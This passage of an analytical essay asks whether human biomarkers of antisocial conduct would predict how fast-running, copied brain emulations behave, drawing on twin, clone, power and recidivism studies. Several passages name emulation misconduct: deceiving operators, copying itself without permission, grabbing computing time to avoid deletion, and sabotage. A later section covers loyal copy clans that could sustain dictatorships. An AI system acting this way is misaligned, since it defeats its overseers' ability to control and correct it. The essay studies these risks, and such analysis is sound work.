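This rule doesn't depend on how long the computer takes to calculate a step. Suppose that each step represents a tenth of a millisecond of the emulation's life, and that one computer calculates a step in exactly that time while another does it 1,000 times faster. If both start from the same s(0), they reach the same s(1), the same s(2), and so on. If the emulation insults a colleague at step 50 million, it does so in the same words on both machines, after 83 minutes on the slow one and 5 seconds on the fast one. If the rule includes random noise, two runs will differ, but every course of events has the same probability on both machines. Speed alone therefore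 can't make a gentle emulation violent, and a marker is as informative about each subjective year on the fast machine as on the slow one.

This holds only if everything speeds up together. If engineers accelerated the brain and left a simulated heart beating 52 times per calendar minute, the emulation would go 19 subjective minutes between beats. They also can't gain speed by making each step cover more time, because that would change the rule F.

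The physical world can't be sped up. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which they would experience as a tenth of a second.

### Waiting for slow people

Living people are the slowest part of a fast emulation's surroundings.

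| What the emulation waits for | Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A short spoken answer | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| A colleague's lunch break | 1 hour | 42 days |
| A night's sleep | 8 hours | 11 months |
| A decision promised for tomorrow | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| A decision promised for next week | 1 week | 19 years |

Psychologists often describe impatience with a hyperbolic formula, in which V is what a delayed reward is worth to someone now, A is its full value, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience:

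V = A/(1 + kD)

If k is 0.01 per day, a reward of A that arrives tomorrow is worth A/1.01, or 0.99A, to a living person. The fast emulation has to wait 1,000 subjective days, so the same reward is worth A/11, or 0.09A, to it. If both are offered 100 euros tomorrow for honest work or 50 euros immediately for cheating, the delayed payment is worth about 99 euros to the person but only about 9 to the emulation. The emulation is therefore far more tempted to cheat, even though its disposition is the same as the donor's.

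Longer waits also magnify differences between donors. A more patient man, with a k of 0.001, values tomorrow's reward at 0.999A, so in ordinary life the two men treat a one-day delay almost identically. At a speed-up of 1,000, he values the same reward at 0.50A and the less patient man values it at 0.09A. A marker related to impatience might therefore predict conduct better in fast emulations than it does in people. But a marker validated on decisions about tomorrow could miss a difference that matters greatly in those emulations.

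The calculation assumes that an emulation would feel delays in subjective time and have the donor's k. The first assumption is plausible for an emulation that stays awake. But an operator could pause the emulation until the answer arrives, so that a one-day delay takes no subjective time, or run it slowly while it deals with people. Hanson expects emulations to change speed by moving to different hardware. The problem therefore mainly affects emulations that have to keep running fast, perhaps because they guard a computer system or supervise other fast emulations.

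### A thousand years in a calendar year

Human studies cover only a short stretch of a fast emulation's life, measured in calendar time. The four-year follow-up of the prisoners who took the error test corresponds to about a day and a half. The Swedish conscripts' average follow-up of 18 years corresponds to less than a week, and the longest records in the heart-rate studies, about 40 years, correspond to 15 days. Beyond that period, no study of people provides direct evidence about how well a marker works.

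Small risks also add up quickly when an emulation runs fast. Suppose that the emulation has a 0.1 per cent chance of seriously harming somebody in each subjective year. A man with the same yearly risk and 40 years to live has about a 4 per cent chance of seriously harming somebody in his remaining life. The fast emulation lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, so its chance of doing so at least once in that year is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1,000).

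That figure assumes that the risk is known and constant. If the clinician knows only that half of similar donors have no risk and the other half have 0.2 per cent a year, the average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one harm falls to 43 per cent. The chance falls much further if the risk declines with age. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every ten subjective years, the total over 1,000 years is only about 1.4 per cent. A safety argument for a fast emulation therefore depends heavily on how its character changes as it ages.

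### How soon a reading goes stale

People's characters are fairly stable, but less so over long periods. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, combined 152 studies that measured the same people's personalities twice. When the measurements were 6.7 years apart, the correlation between them was 0.54 in the student years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. An emulation running about 1,000 times faster than a human brain would live through 6.7 years in about two and a half days.

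Much of the stability disappears over a lifetime. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) compared teachers' ratings of 174 Scottish children with ratings of the same people 63 years later. None of the six traits correlated significantly, although stability of mood showed some persistence after an adjustment for differences between raters. The emulation would live 63 years in 23 days. The donor is 40, so his character is probably more settled than a 14-year-old's, and some of the loss in both studies reflects imprecise questionnaires. Even so, a clinician would have to repeat a personality assessment every two or three calendar days to keep it less than seven subjective years old.

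Offending also tends to decline with age. *Life-Course Desisters?* (Sampson and Laub, 2003) traced 500 Massachusetts men who had been in reform schools as boys, and found that offending eventually declined in every group, including the men with the worst childhoods. Hanson expects older emulations, similarly, to lie less and commit fewer crimes. He also expects their minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, or a few calendar months at this speed. Both are conjectures about ages that nobody has reached. People may offend less as they age partly because their bodies weaken or because they marry and find steady work, and these causes might not apply to an emulation without an ageing body or a family. If the decline comes from experience, it might continue as an emulation ages.

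A fast emulation might also have little company, and studies of human isolation cover short periods by comparison. In the longest simulated flight to Mars, six men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days, a period that an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience in 12 and a half hours. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars*, found large differences between the men. One reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of weeks, while two showed no disturbance. The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other. Six volunteers are too few for firm conclusions, but an emulation left running alone overnight at that speed would have been isolated for longer than the crew was, so a reading taken the day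 before may no longer describe it.

Some readings become outdated faster than others. The donor's gene variants never change, and his heart rate predicted so little to begin with that an old reading is not much less useful than a new one. A morning reading of his mood or his response to stress might be useless by the afternoon.

### One reading for thousands of copies

An operator who needs 1,000 years of work in one calendar year could run one emulation 1,000 times faster or 1,000 copies at the ordinary rate. Each copy would be only a year older at the end. If the risk of harm halved every ten years, the fast emulation would spend most of its 1,000 years at a much lower risk than it started with, while each copy would stay close to the starting level. If the copies' risks were independent, the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 62 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for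 the fast emulation.

All emulations started from the same saved state (a copy group) have the same readings on file. If the donor's heart rate was 52 beats per minute, it is 52 for every copy. Nobody can use that reading to choose the safest copies, so its AUC within the group is 0.5, no better than chance. This would be true even of a marker that distinguished perfectly between donors.

Once the copies have lived apart for a while, their results on fresh tests would begin to differ, but these differences might not mean what differences between people mean. If one copy's simulated heart came to beat more slowly than another's, there would be little reason to expect that copy to behave worse. The Swedish family study traced the link between heart rate and crime to causes that relatives share, and copies share even more than twins do.

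### Nearly all safe or nearly all dangerous

Copies share a disposition, so they also share the risk that it is a bad one. Suppose that one donor in a hundred has an undetected dangerous disposition, and that an operator wants 10,000 emulations. If copies of the same donor are all alike in this respect, the expected number of dangerous emulations is 100 however many donors are used, but the number of donors greatly affects how likely the actual number is to be far from 100.

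| Population | Expected number dangerous | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 1,000 | Chance of at least 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unrelated emulations | 100 | Almost certain | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Ten donors, 1,000 copies each | 100 | 9.6% | 9.6% | About 1 in 40 million |
| One donor, 10,000 copies | 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The unrelated population would almost always contain between about 70 and 130 dangerous emulations. The group copied from one donor would contain either none or 10,000. Which is safer depends on the harm people fear. If one dangerous emulation could cause a catastrophe, copies of one donor are much safer, because there is a 99 per cent chance that none is dangerous. If institutions could cope with a hundred dangerous emulations but not with thousands acting alike, unrelated donors are safer.

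Existing markers would hardly improve these odds. If heart rate predicted dangerous dispositions as well as it predicted violent convictions among the Swedish conscripts, choosing a donor with a high heart rate instead of a low one might lower the risk from about 1.2 to 0.85 per cent. The operator would still be relying on one person's disposition for all 10,000 copies.

A fault in the scan would spread in the same way. If the software lost some of the fibres between the donor's frontal and temporal lobes, every copy would lack them, whereas a brain injury to one twin leaves the other unharmed.

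### Ten thousand emulations, eleven cases

A company might one day report that it has run 10,000 emulations for a year without a serious incident. If they came from ten donors, its evidence would be much weaker than it sounds. Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping reduces the effective size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of copies per donor, and the correlation ρ is the share of the variation in conduct that lies between donors rather than between copies of the same donor. If copies of the same donor behave almost alike, with a ρ of 0.9, then 1,000 copies per donor give a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.9, or about 900. A sample of 10,000 copies is then equivalent to about 11 independent cases.

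| ρ | Design effect with 1,000 copies per donor | Independent cases in 10,000 emulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 910 |

If 10,000 independent emulations had all proved safe, the company could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of emulations from similar donors were dangerous. With 11 independent cases, it could say only that the share was below about 24 per cent. To lower that limit, the company needs more donors rather than more copies, because even a million copies of each current donor would be equivalent to about 11 independent cases at the same ρ.

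The same limit applies to testing whether heart rate still predicts conduct after emulation. Ten donors provide ten heart rates, however many copies are run. A study needs about 780 independent people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, so it would need emulations of roughly that many donors. Running many copies would show very precisely how each donor's emulation usually behaves, which is useful for decisions about those donors but adds little to knowledge of the marker.

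### How far identical starts diverge

The value of ρ depends on how quickly copies diverge. No human mind has been copied, so the nearest evidence comes from genetically identical people and animals.

Rhee and Waldman's 2002 meta-analysis of 51 twin and adoption studies attributed 43 per cent of the variation in antisocial behaviour to influences that twins raised together do not share, a category that also includes measurement error. This implies a correlation of about 0.57 between identical twins. If copies of the same donor were correlated to the same degree, ten donors with 1,000 copies each would be equivalent to about 18 independent cases. But copies should begin much more alike than twins, who have different brains from the start and decades to grow apart.

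Twins also differ in friends, schools and accidents, but researchers can largely remove such differences in animals. The Amazon molly is a small fish whose young are genetic copies of their mother and need no parental care. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, moved 26 newborn mollies into identical tanks and photographed each one every three seconds for ten weeks. On the first day, 65 per cent of the variation in hourly swimming speed came from lasting differences between fish rather than fluctuations within each fish. These differences widened gradually, and fish that swam fast in their first week still tended to swim fast in their tenth. Behaviour also predicted later behaviour better as the fish grew older.

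*Born This Way: Individuality Is Seeded Before Birth and Robust to Ecological Stress* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks and found less individuality in swimming speed. A fish's mother accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in speed, and lasting differences between her offspring for only 6 per cent. For time spent near a shelter, the figures were 2 and 27 per cent. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother, but they had only eight mothers. Gallagher and colleagues think their own larger numbers partly explain the disagreement. About half of their fish lived in water carrying a predator's scent. These fish swam more slowly and hid more, but differed from one another about as much as the other fish did. A shared hardship might similarly change the average behaviour of a group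 of copies without making them diverge.

Researchers agree more on whether clones develop differences than on what increases them. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) expected clonal fish to differ more if they had lived with others, but these fish varied no more than fish kept alone from birth. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) acknowledged in *Author Correction* that they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish, but the corrected analysis led to the same conclusion.

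In mice, social life seems to matter more. Michigan Public (2025) describes how Matthew Zipple and his colleagues gave around a hundred genetically identical mice the same early environment and resources to see whether inequality would develop. Males compete for territory, and this competition magnified small differences in early luck until the males lived very different lives. This effect did not appear in females, which did not compete in this way. If emulations are similar, copies that compete for the same job or computer time could diverge faster than copies that work separately.

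Divergence can also involve the brain. Bogado Lopes, Senko and colleagues (2023), in *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, tracked 38 genetically identical female mice for 12 weeks in a network of 70 connected cages. Some kept exploring widely while others gradually settled down, and the differences between individuals grew. The sizes of brain regions were also correlated differently among 15 persistent explorers than among 15 mice that had settled down. The comparison left out eight mice that fit neither group, which sharpened the contrast, and it can't show whether exploring changed the brains or the brains led to the exploring. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes a feedback loop in which a slightly bolder mouse explores more, exploring alters its brain, and the altered brain makes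 it bolder still.

### Why a copied mind is a different case

Two copies of the donor's emulation would share every memory, habit and connection, not just genes as twins, fish and mice do. At the moment of copying, the copies' dispositions would be identical and ρ would be 1, so they could not show the differences that Laskowski and colleagues found on the first day of life.

Unlike any two animals, two copies that receive exactly the same inputs and the same random numbers will never diverge. In practice, each copy will do different work and meet different people, and because brains are probably chaotic, their thoughts could differ within moments. Their characters need not change so quickly, and after a few hours both copies might still have the same short temper. The donor is also 40, and both the fish and the personality studies suggest that older individuals change more slowly than young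 ones.

Other differences could make copies diverge more than twins do. One copy might live for a few days while another lives for a thousand subjective years, and one might spend that time alone while another manages a large organisation. An operator could also edit only one copy. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. But his post *Help Me Imagine* suggests that copies might deliberately live alike, down to the films they watch and what they eat for dinner, because each could then learn more from what happened to the others. Living alike would keep ρ high and their mistakes correlated.

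On this evidence, ρ should start at 1 and fall as the copies accumulate subjective time and different experiences, but nobody knows how fast. A company that reports on its emulations should therefore measure ρ from the copies' conduct, and measure it again as they age. Until it does, the safest way to judge its evidence is to count each donor as one case.

### Loyalty among copies

Copies that share a disposition might also cooperate unusually well. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. All copies of a saved state start with the same motives and loyalties, so an operator could study some copies closely, choose a trustworthy state and start as many emulations from it as the work required. To stop their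 values from drifting, copies would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced with fresh copies of the same state.

People differ in whether they would accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deletion as losing the memory of a day. Others might accept it for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Shulman expects groups of such people to outcompete emulations that want to go on living, because the groups could reuse copies of their best workers at their best moments and discard failed experiments.

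He thinks copies of one reliable brain state could staff an army, a civil service and a police force whose loyalties never changed. These institutions could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. The copies might also be willing to start a war in which 90 per cent of them would die, because the group could replace them. An individual with a low risk of antisocial conduct could still help fight such a war or sustain a dictatorship out of loyalty. Studies of heart rate and error responses measured crimes that people mostly committed for themselves, so they provide no evidence about how someone would behave as one of a million loyal copies.

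In *The Age of Em*, Hanson agrees that copies would trust each other. All copies of one person form a clan, which they trust more than people trust their families or identical twins, and the clan avoids arguments and competition between members. He sees this closeness partly as a problem, because clan members would favour each other at work, and he expects other institutions to need strong rules against such favouritism.

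But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson rejects the step from shared values to enormous, unified groups. His reasons are:

- People with identical values can still coordinate badly, since they may have different information or misunderstand each other.
- Copies that adapt to different work may change their values along with their skills, and detecting the changes could be expensive.
- A group that keeps returning to one saved state loses most of what its members learn, so it would innovate less.
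- Contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains, because an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists.

He concludes that copying might make organisations somewhat larger, but that it gives no particular reason to expect organisations the size of a civilisation. The history of firms and nations, whose members share values much less than family members do, supports him. But Shulman's strongest point still holds, because a firm can't restore its employees to the state they were in when it decided to trust them.

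A reader commenting on Hanson's post pointed out that sharing a value helps a group only if the value favours the group. Copies that each care most about their own survival share a value, but they would still fight over the last computer. This problem matters more for antisocial donors. Copies of a callous, self-interested donor might betray each other as readily as they would betray strangers. They would then be less likely to conspire together than copies of a devoted patriot, but each would be more dangerous to the people it dealt with.

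Regular resets would also keep the readings from going out of date. If every copy starts from the donor's saved state and ends after one subjective day, no copy is ever more than a subjective day older than the state clinicians examined, even after a century of calendar time. But the resets would also prevent the emulation from learning from punishment or growing out of a bad temper.

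## New incentives and new kinds of harmful conduct

The studies behind the donor's two readings recorded assaults, arrests, convictions and ratings of aggression. An emulation can't physically assault anyone or be held in a cell. The people who run the donor's emulation would worry instead that it might deceive them about its work, take computing time that belongs to somebody else, copy itself without permission or sabotage a project. None of the marker studies recorded such conduct.

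A much smaller change in the outcome being predicted is enough to make a prediction inaccurate. OxRec, a tool developed in Sweden, estimates a released prisoner's risk of violent reoffending from 14 facts such as age, previous violence and drug use. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 1,770 people. The Swedish developers had counted only convictions, and 21 per cent of their sample reoffended within two years. The English study also counted people whom the police suspected of a violent offence, and the figure was 43 per cent. Official reoffending rates are similar in the two countries, so Beaudry and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the broader definition. OxRec's probabilities were much too low for the English sample until the researchers adjusted them.

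The emulation's incentives would also be new. Its operator could delete it at the end of a task or edit its character, which no prisoner has had to fear. It would need computing time as a person needs food, so an emulation that steals computing time may be more like a hungry person stealing food than a thrill-seeking burglar. The risk of physical injury would not deter it from fighting. If it runs faster than people think, long waits for them could tempt it to misbehave, as could having loyal copies of itself to help.

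### Impulsive, callous or neither

An emulation could misbehave because it is impulsive, meaning it tends to act without thinking about the consequences, or because it is callous, meaning it is indifferent to other people's suffering. It could also misbehave from motives that involve neither trait.

| Conduct | From impulsivity | From callousness | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving operators | A quick lie to get out of trouble | A fraud for which a colleague takes the blame | Hiding a change of opinion for fear of editing |
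| Taking computing resources | Grabbing spare capacity out of boredom | Taking capacity that a hospital needs | Taking enough to avoid deletion |
| Copying itself without permission | Starting a copy on a whim to finish a job | Making copies to do miserable work, then deleting them | Keeping a backup in order to survive |
| Sabotage | Wrecking a project in a rage | Ruining a rival's work for a bonus | Disabling a weapon on principle |

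The donor's weak error response is most relevant to impulsive misconduct, because the go/no-go task tests whether a person can hold back a movement. His slow heart rate is probably weak evidence of callousness, since slow heart rates in the British birth cohort were associated with sensation seeking but not with callous traits. Cortical surface area is a better candidate marker for callous misconduct, because in the American prison study it was associated with scores for the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy.

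*Biosocial studies of antisocial behavior* (Van Hazebroek, Wermink and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 studies of how biological and social risks combine. In adverse social conditions, low arousal was associated with proactive aggression, which people use to get something, and high arousal with reactive aggression, an angry response to provocation. On that evidence, a slow heart rate is more relevant to calculated harm than to outbursts. Serious misconduct by an emulation would usually take calculation, although it need not involve aggression.

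The closest human evidence on non-violent abuse of a position comes from a corruption game in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*. Among inmates who played public officials, those who made as much as they could from bribes, which reduced total welfare, had higher psychopathy scores than those who put quality first. They scored higher on both halves of the questionnaire, one mainly about callous and manipulative attitudes and the other mainly about impulsiveness. However, the game did not require months of concealment. An emulation that wanted to copy itself secretly might have to deceive several people for a long time, and an impulsive one would probably give itself away.

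A marker of impulsivity or callousness can't identify an emulation that misbehaves out of fear or principle. If such misconduct were unrelated to the marker and made up half the variance in misconduct, the marker's correlation of 0.10 with other misconduct would shrink to 0.07 for misconduct overall.

### How a setting can reverse a marker

An impulsive man may commit more assaults than a patient one but fewer elaborate frauds. A marker of impulsivity could therefore predict more misconduct in one setting and less in another. Let m be the marker, in standard deviations from the average. Let E be the setting, with 0 for ordinary life, where many offences take seconds, and 1 for a setting where serious misconduct takes months of concealment. A simple model of a person's risk, as a score rather than a probability, is:

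risk = a + bm + cE + dmE

Here a is an average person's risk in ordinary life, and b is the marker's slope there. The setting changes everybody's risk by cE and the marker's slope by dE, so the slope in any setting is b + dE. If b is 0.2 and d is −0.3, the slope is 0.2 at E = 0 and −0.1 at E = 1.

Suppose a committee is choosing between two candidates, one a standard deviation above the average on this marker and the other a standard deviation below. The low scorer's risk is 0.4 lower in ordinary life but 0.2 higher at E = 1. If the committee relied on studies of ordinary life, it would choose the low scorer, who would be the riskier emulation.

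If d were zero, the setting would shift everyone's risk equally and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking fails only when d is large enough to cancel or reverse b, which in this example happens when E reaches two-thirds. A study can also miss the reversal. If a third of the participants were at E = 0 and the rest at E = 1, with the same spread of m in both settings, the average slope would be zero. The researchers might conclude that the marker was useless, although it predicted conduct in both settings, in opposite directions.

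### Benign and adverse homes

Many researchers have looked for such interactions between biology and childhood surroundings, but they disagree about the direction. According to the social push hypothesis of Sarnoff Mednick, Adrian Raine and Peter Venables, biology is more closely related to antisocial behaviour in people from benign homes. On this view, children in violent homes have so many social reasons to offend that biology adds little, while those reasons are weaker in comfortable homes, so biological differences are easier to see. Under the rival diathesis-stress theory, a biological vulnerability does most harm to people who grow up in bad conditions.

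Van Hazebroek and colleagues examined how antisocial behaviour is associated with complications before or around birth and with measures of bodily arousal. The associations were generally stronger in adverse surroundings, which counts against the social push hypothesis that biological factors matter more in benign ones. They were also stronger for more severe and violent behaviour.

But the two sides may partly be answering different questions. In this invented example, each kind of home has 1,000 children, 200 of whom have the marker.

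| | Benign homes | Adverse homes |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders among the 200 with the marker | 12 (6%) | 60 (30%) |
| Offenders among the 800 without it | 16 (2%) | 160 (20%) |
| Extra risk with the marker | 4 points | 10 points |
| Offenders who have the marker | 43% | 27% |
| Non-offenders who have the marker | 19% | 18% |

Researchers studying the same children could correctly reach opposite conclusions about where the relation is stronger, depending on what they measure. The marker adds more to a child's risk in adverse homes, where it adds 10 percentage points. But the gap between offenders and non-offenders in the share with the marker is larger in benign homes, at 24 points compared with 9 in adverse homes.

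A clinician predicting the emulation's conduct would care about the extra risk, so the review's result is more relevant. But that result concerns homes that shaped people over many years. An accurate scan would preserve the effects of the donor's childhood, so knowing what kind of home he came from might help the clinician interpret his readings. It would be much less help in predicting what happens to a marker when a 40-year-old's surroundings suddenly change.

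### The MAOA gene and maltreatment

The best-known interaction between a biological marker and a setting involves MAOA, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. In 2002, Avshalom Caspi and his colleagues reported that childhood maltreatment predicted later antisocial behaviour in males with a low-activity version of the gene. If E is maltreatment and m is the low-activity version, this means d is positive.

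*Gene–environment interaction of monoamine oxidase A in relation to antisocial behaviour* (Nilsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2018) reviews the later research. Meta-analyses in 2006 and 2014 supported the finding in males. The 2014 meta-analysis, which drew on 27 papers, found no significant interaction in females, although maltreatment was weakly associated with antisocial behaviour in those with two high-activity copies of the gene.

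One study in the review, of 692 men in prison for violent crimes, reported that those with the low-activity version were the least aggressive if they had not been physically neglected as children, but more aggressive than other men if they had. Without knowing whether a man had been neglected, one could not tell from his gene variant whether to raise or lower an estimate of his aggression.

However, the evidence for the interaction is shaky. A study of 4,316 American males, much larger than most, found no interaction. *Interplay between genome-wide implicated genetic variants and environmental factors*, which used a British birth cohort, found one in females but not in males with the low-activity version. Van Hazebroek and colleagues left genes out of their review, partly because studies of single genes had generally been inconclusive and too small.

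These studies also run many tests, so some results may be significant by chance. Even in the prison sample, the interaction appeared for aggression but not for impulsivity or hostility. A team that tests three kinds of adversity against three kinds of behaviour has a 37 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if none has any real relation to the gene, assuming that the nine tests are independent. The MAOA literature therefore illustrates well how a marker could reverse, but it is only weak evidence that one has.

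### Power and temptation

Experiments can change an adult's setting within minutes, which makes them more relevant to emulation than studies of childhood. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss business students power over other people's pay. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students became leaders. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had an extra option that brought them 150 points at a cost of 180.

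The estimated chance that a leader would take points from followers was 39 per cent with one follower and no extra option, about 60 per cent with either more followers or the extra option, and 78 per cent with both. The researchers appointed these leaders at random rather than for their ambition.

The experiment increased temptation along with power, because the extra option made selfishness three times as profitable. The researchers also kept the ratio between the leader's gain and the group's loss constant, so each follower lost less when the group was larger. An emulation could face a similar temptation on a larger scale, for example if it could take a second of computing time from each of a million users.

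A second experiment examined differences between people, and began with the students voting on what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option. After hearing the result, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. A randomly chosen 72 of them gained two more followers after five decisions and a very selfish option after ten. Selfish choices were most common among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone. Bendahan and colleagues had predicted that testosterone would make no difference among leaders with little power. If so, b in the equation would be zero and d positive, and a marker that is useless in ordinary life would become useful once somebody has power.

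With so few leaders, the result needs replication. If testosterone were unrelated to selfishness among the 96 leaders with low power, an experiment of this size would need a correlation of about 0.42 among the other 72 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Repeated decisions make the measure of each leader's selfishness more reliable, but they do not increase the number of leaders. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* tested 1,002 young adults on similar games and found no link between how they played and the testosterone in their hair. That study did not give some players more power than others, so it casts doubt on a general link but does not directly test the interaction between testosterone and power.

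Other work suggests that testosterone can push people in opposite directions. *Testosterone promotes either dominance or submissiveness in the Ultimatum Game* (Inoue, Takahashi and colleagues, 2017) reported that its effect on bargaining depended on the players' social rank. This could be a problem for emulations, because the same emulation might be a junior assistant one day and supervise a thousand copies the next.

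A position of power may also change the trait itself. Mead (2018) proposed that power corrupts people by making them more narcissistic, in particular by making them feel entitled to special treatment, and that this effect is strongest in people with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which all 206 participants heard that they had achieved the best leadership score, but only half heard that they would be the boss in a group task. If power does inflate narcissism, a personality test taken before an emulation was promoted would underestimate its narcissism afterwards. The equation above omits this effect because it treats m as fixed when E changes.

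Psychologists have long argued that personality matters most in "weak" situations, where people have few constraints. A closely supervised emulation that can only answer questions would be in a strong situation, so its disposition might make little difference. If its operator then gave it control of a data centre, its disposition could matter a great deal. Months of good behaviour under supervision would therefore be poor evidence about its conduct afterwards. Dolan (2025) describes a similar pattern among people in *Some with psychopathic traits stay out of trouble*. Strict parental monitoring and higher social status appeared to make crime less likely among those with psychopathic traits.

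Some traits predict conduct in several situations. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, honesty, measured by a personality questionnaire, predicted how selfishly leaders behaved at the start, but it did not protect them from the effect of power. Among the prison inmates, those who failed to cooperate, failed to return trust or acted out of spite had higher psychopathy scores, as did the corrupt officials. These experiments tested the same people in different games, but all the games involved small sums of money and familiar ideas about fairness.

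### Ten years later in Chicago

The strongest human evidence that predictions can fail in a new setting comes from one city, Chicago. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,057 people from a representative sample of the city's neighbourhoods. The older group was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group in the mid-1990s. The researchers trained models on the older group to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger group. One version used six well-known risk factors, including sex, self-control and family poverty, and the other used 35.

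| Model | AUC in older group | AUC in younger group | Overprediction in younger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six risk factors | 0.73 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 35 risk factors | 0.73 | 0.71 | 56% |

The models were well calibrated for the older group. In the younger group, when the six-factor model predicted a 40 per cent chance of arrest, only about 21 per cent of people were arrested. Crime and arrests in Chicago had fallen steeply in the meantime. The models overpredicted arrests in all three racial and ethnic groups the researchers examined, and among people with very low self-control. Even with arrests at age 17 or 18 added, the models overpredicted later arrests by about 67 and 35 per cent.

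It is less clear how badly the rankings failed. Montana and colleagues also trained models on the younger group and compared their rankings of the same young people with those from the older group's models. On average, only 53 per cent of those in the riskiest quarter of one ranking were in the riskiest quarter of the other, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.76. As a check, the researchers applied different statistical methods to the older group and found much closer agreement, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.99. But those methods were all trained on the same people, whereas the older and younger groups' models were trained on separate and fairly small samples. Models trained on two random halves of the older group might also have produced quite different rankings. The modest fall in AUC, especially for the larger model, suggests that much of the ranking survived.

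The predictors changed in different ways. The coefficients below show how strongly each was associated with arrest in the six-factor model.

| Predictor | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Male sex | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 |

Having an immigrant caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older group and more in the younger one, a reversal similar to the one in the equation. The apparent reversal for poverty could be due to chance, and the researchers caution that which predictors are unstable depends on which other variables the model includes. Self-control, the predictor closest to a disposition, hardly changed.

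In *Marked by Time* (2026), a book based on the same Chicago project, Sampson reports that people born in the 1980s with high self-control were arrested at age 20 as often as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. Sampson, a sociologist who also worked on the 2023 study, concludes that the meaning of self-control for real-world outcomes had changed. The coefficients support a narrower conclusion, that low self-control still distinguished people of the same generation about as well as before, but arrests had become much less common at every level of self-control.

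*Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021), which drew on the same project, found that the share of people in the non-offending group was nearly 15 percentage points higher among those born in the mid-1990s than among those born in the 1980s. This gap was larger than the differences associated with self-control or childhood poverty. All this evidence comes from one city during an unusual fall in crime. Earlier work on the project suggests that about half of the shift came from changes in people's behaviour and half from changes in policing, which affected whether conduct led to an arrest.

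### From Sweden to Tajikistan

OxRec has had more success in new places. Researchers have tested it in three countries outside Sweden, and it ranked released prisoners moderately well in each.

| Country | People in the test | Period | AUC for violent reoffending | Probabilities before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | More than 14,000 | 2 years | 0.76 | Home country |
| Netherlands | 9,072 | 2 years | 0.68 | Too high |
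| England | 1,770 | 2 years | 0.71 | Too low |
| Tajikistan | 970 | 1 year | 0.69 | Too low |

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, describe how to correct the probabilities. OxRec adds up a person's risk factors, with a weight for each, to give a score L. It then calculates:

risk = 1 − S^exp(L)

S is the probability that somebody with a score of zero does not reoffend. To recalibrate the tool for the Netherlands, the researchers changed S for a two-year period from 0.68 to 0.78 and multiplied the scores by 0.76, with a small correction for a missing variable.

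| Score L | Risk with Swedish settings | Risk with Dutch settings |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 32% | 22% |
| 1 | 65% | 41% |

Everyone's risk falls, but their ranking by risk doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same. Fazel and colleagues warn that this method is not enough if individual risk factors have very different effects in the new country. In that case, researchers may have to build a new tool.

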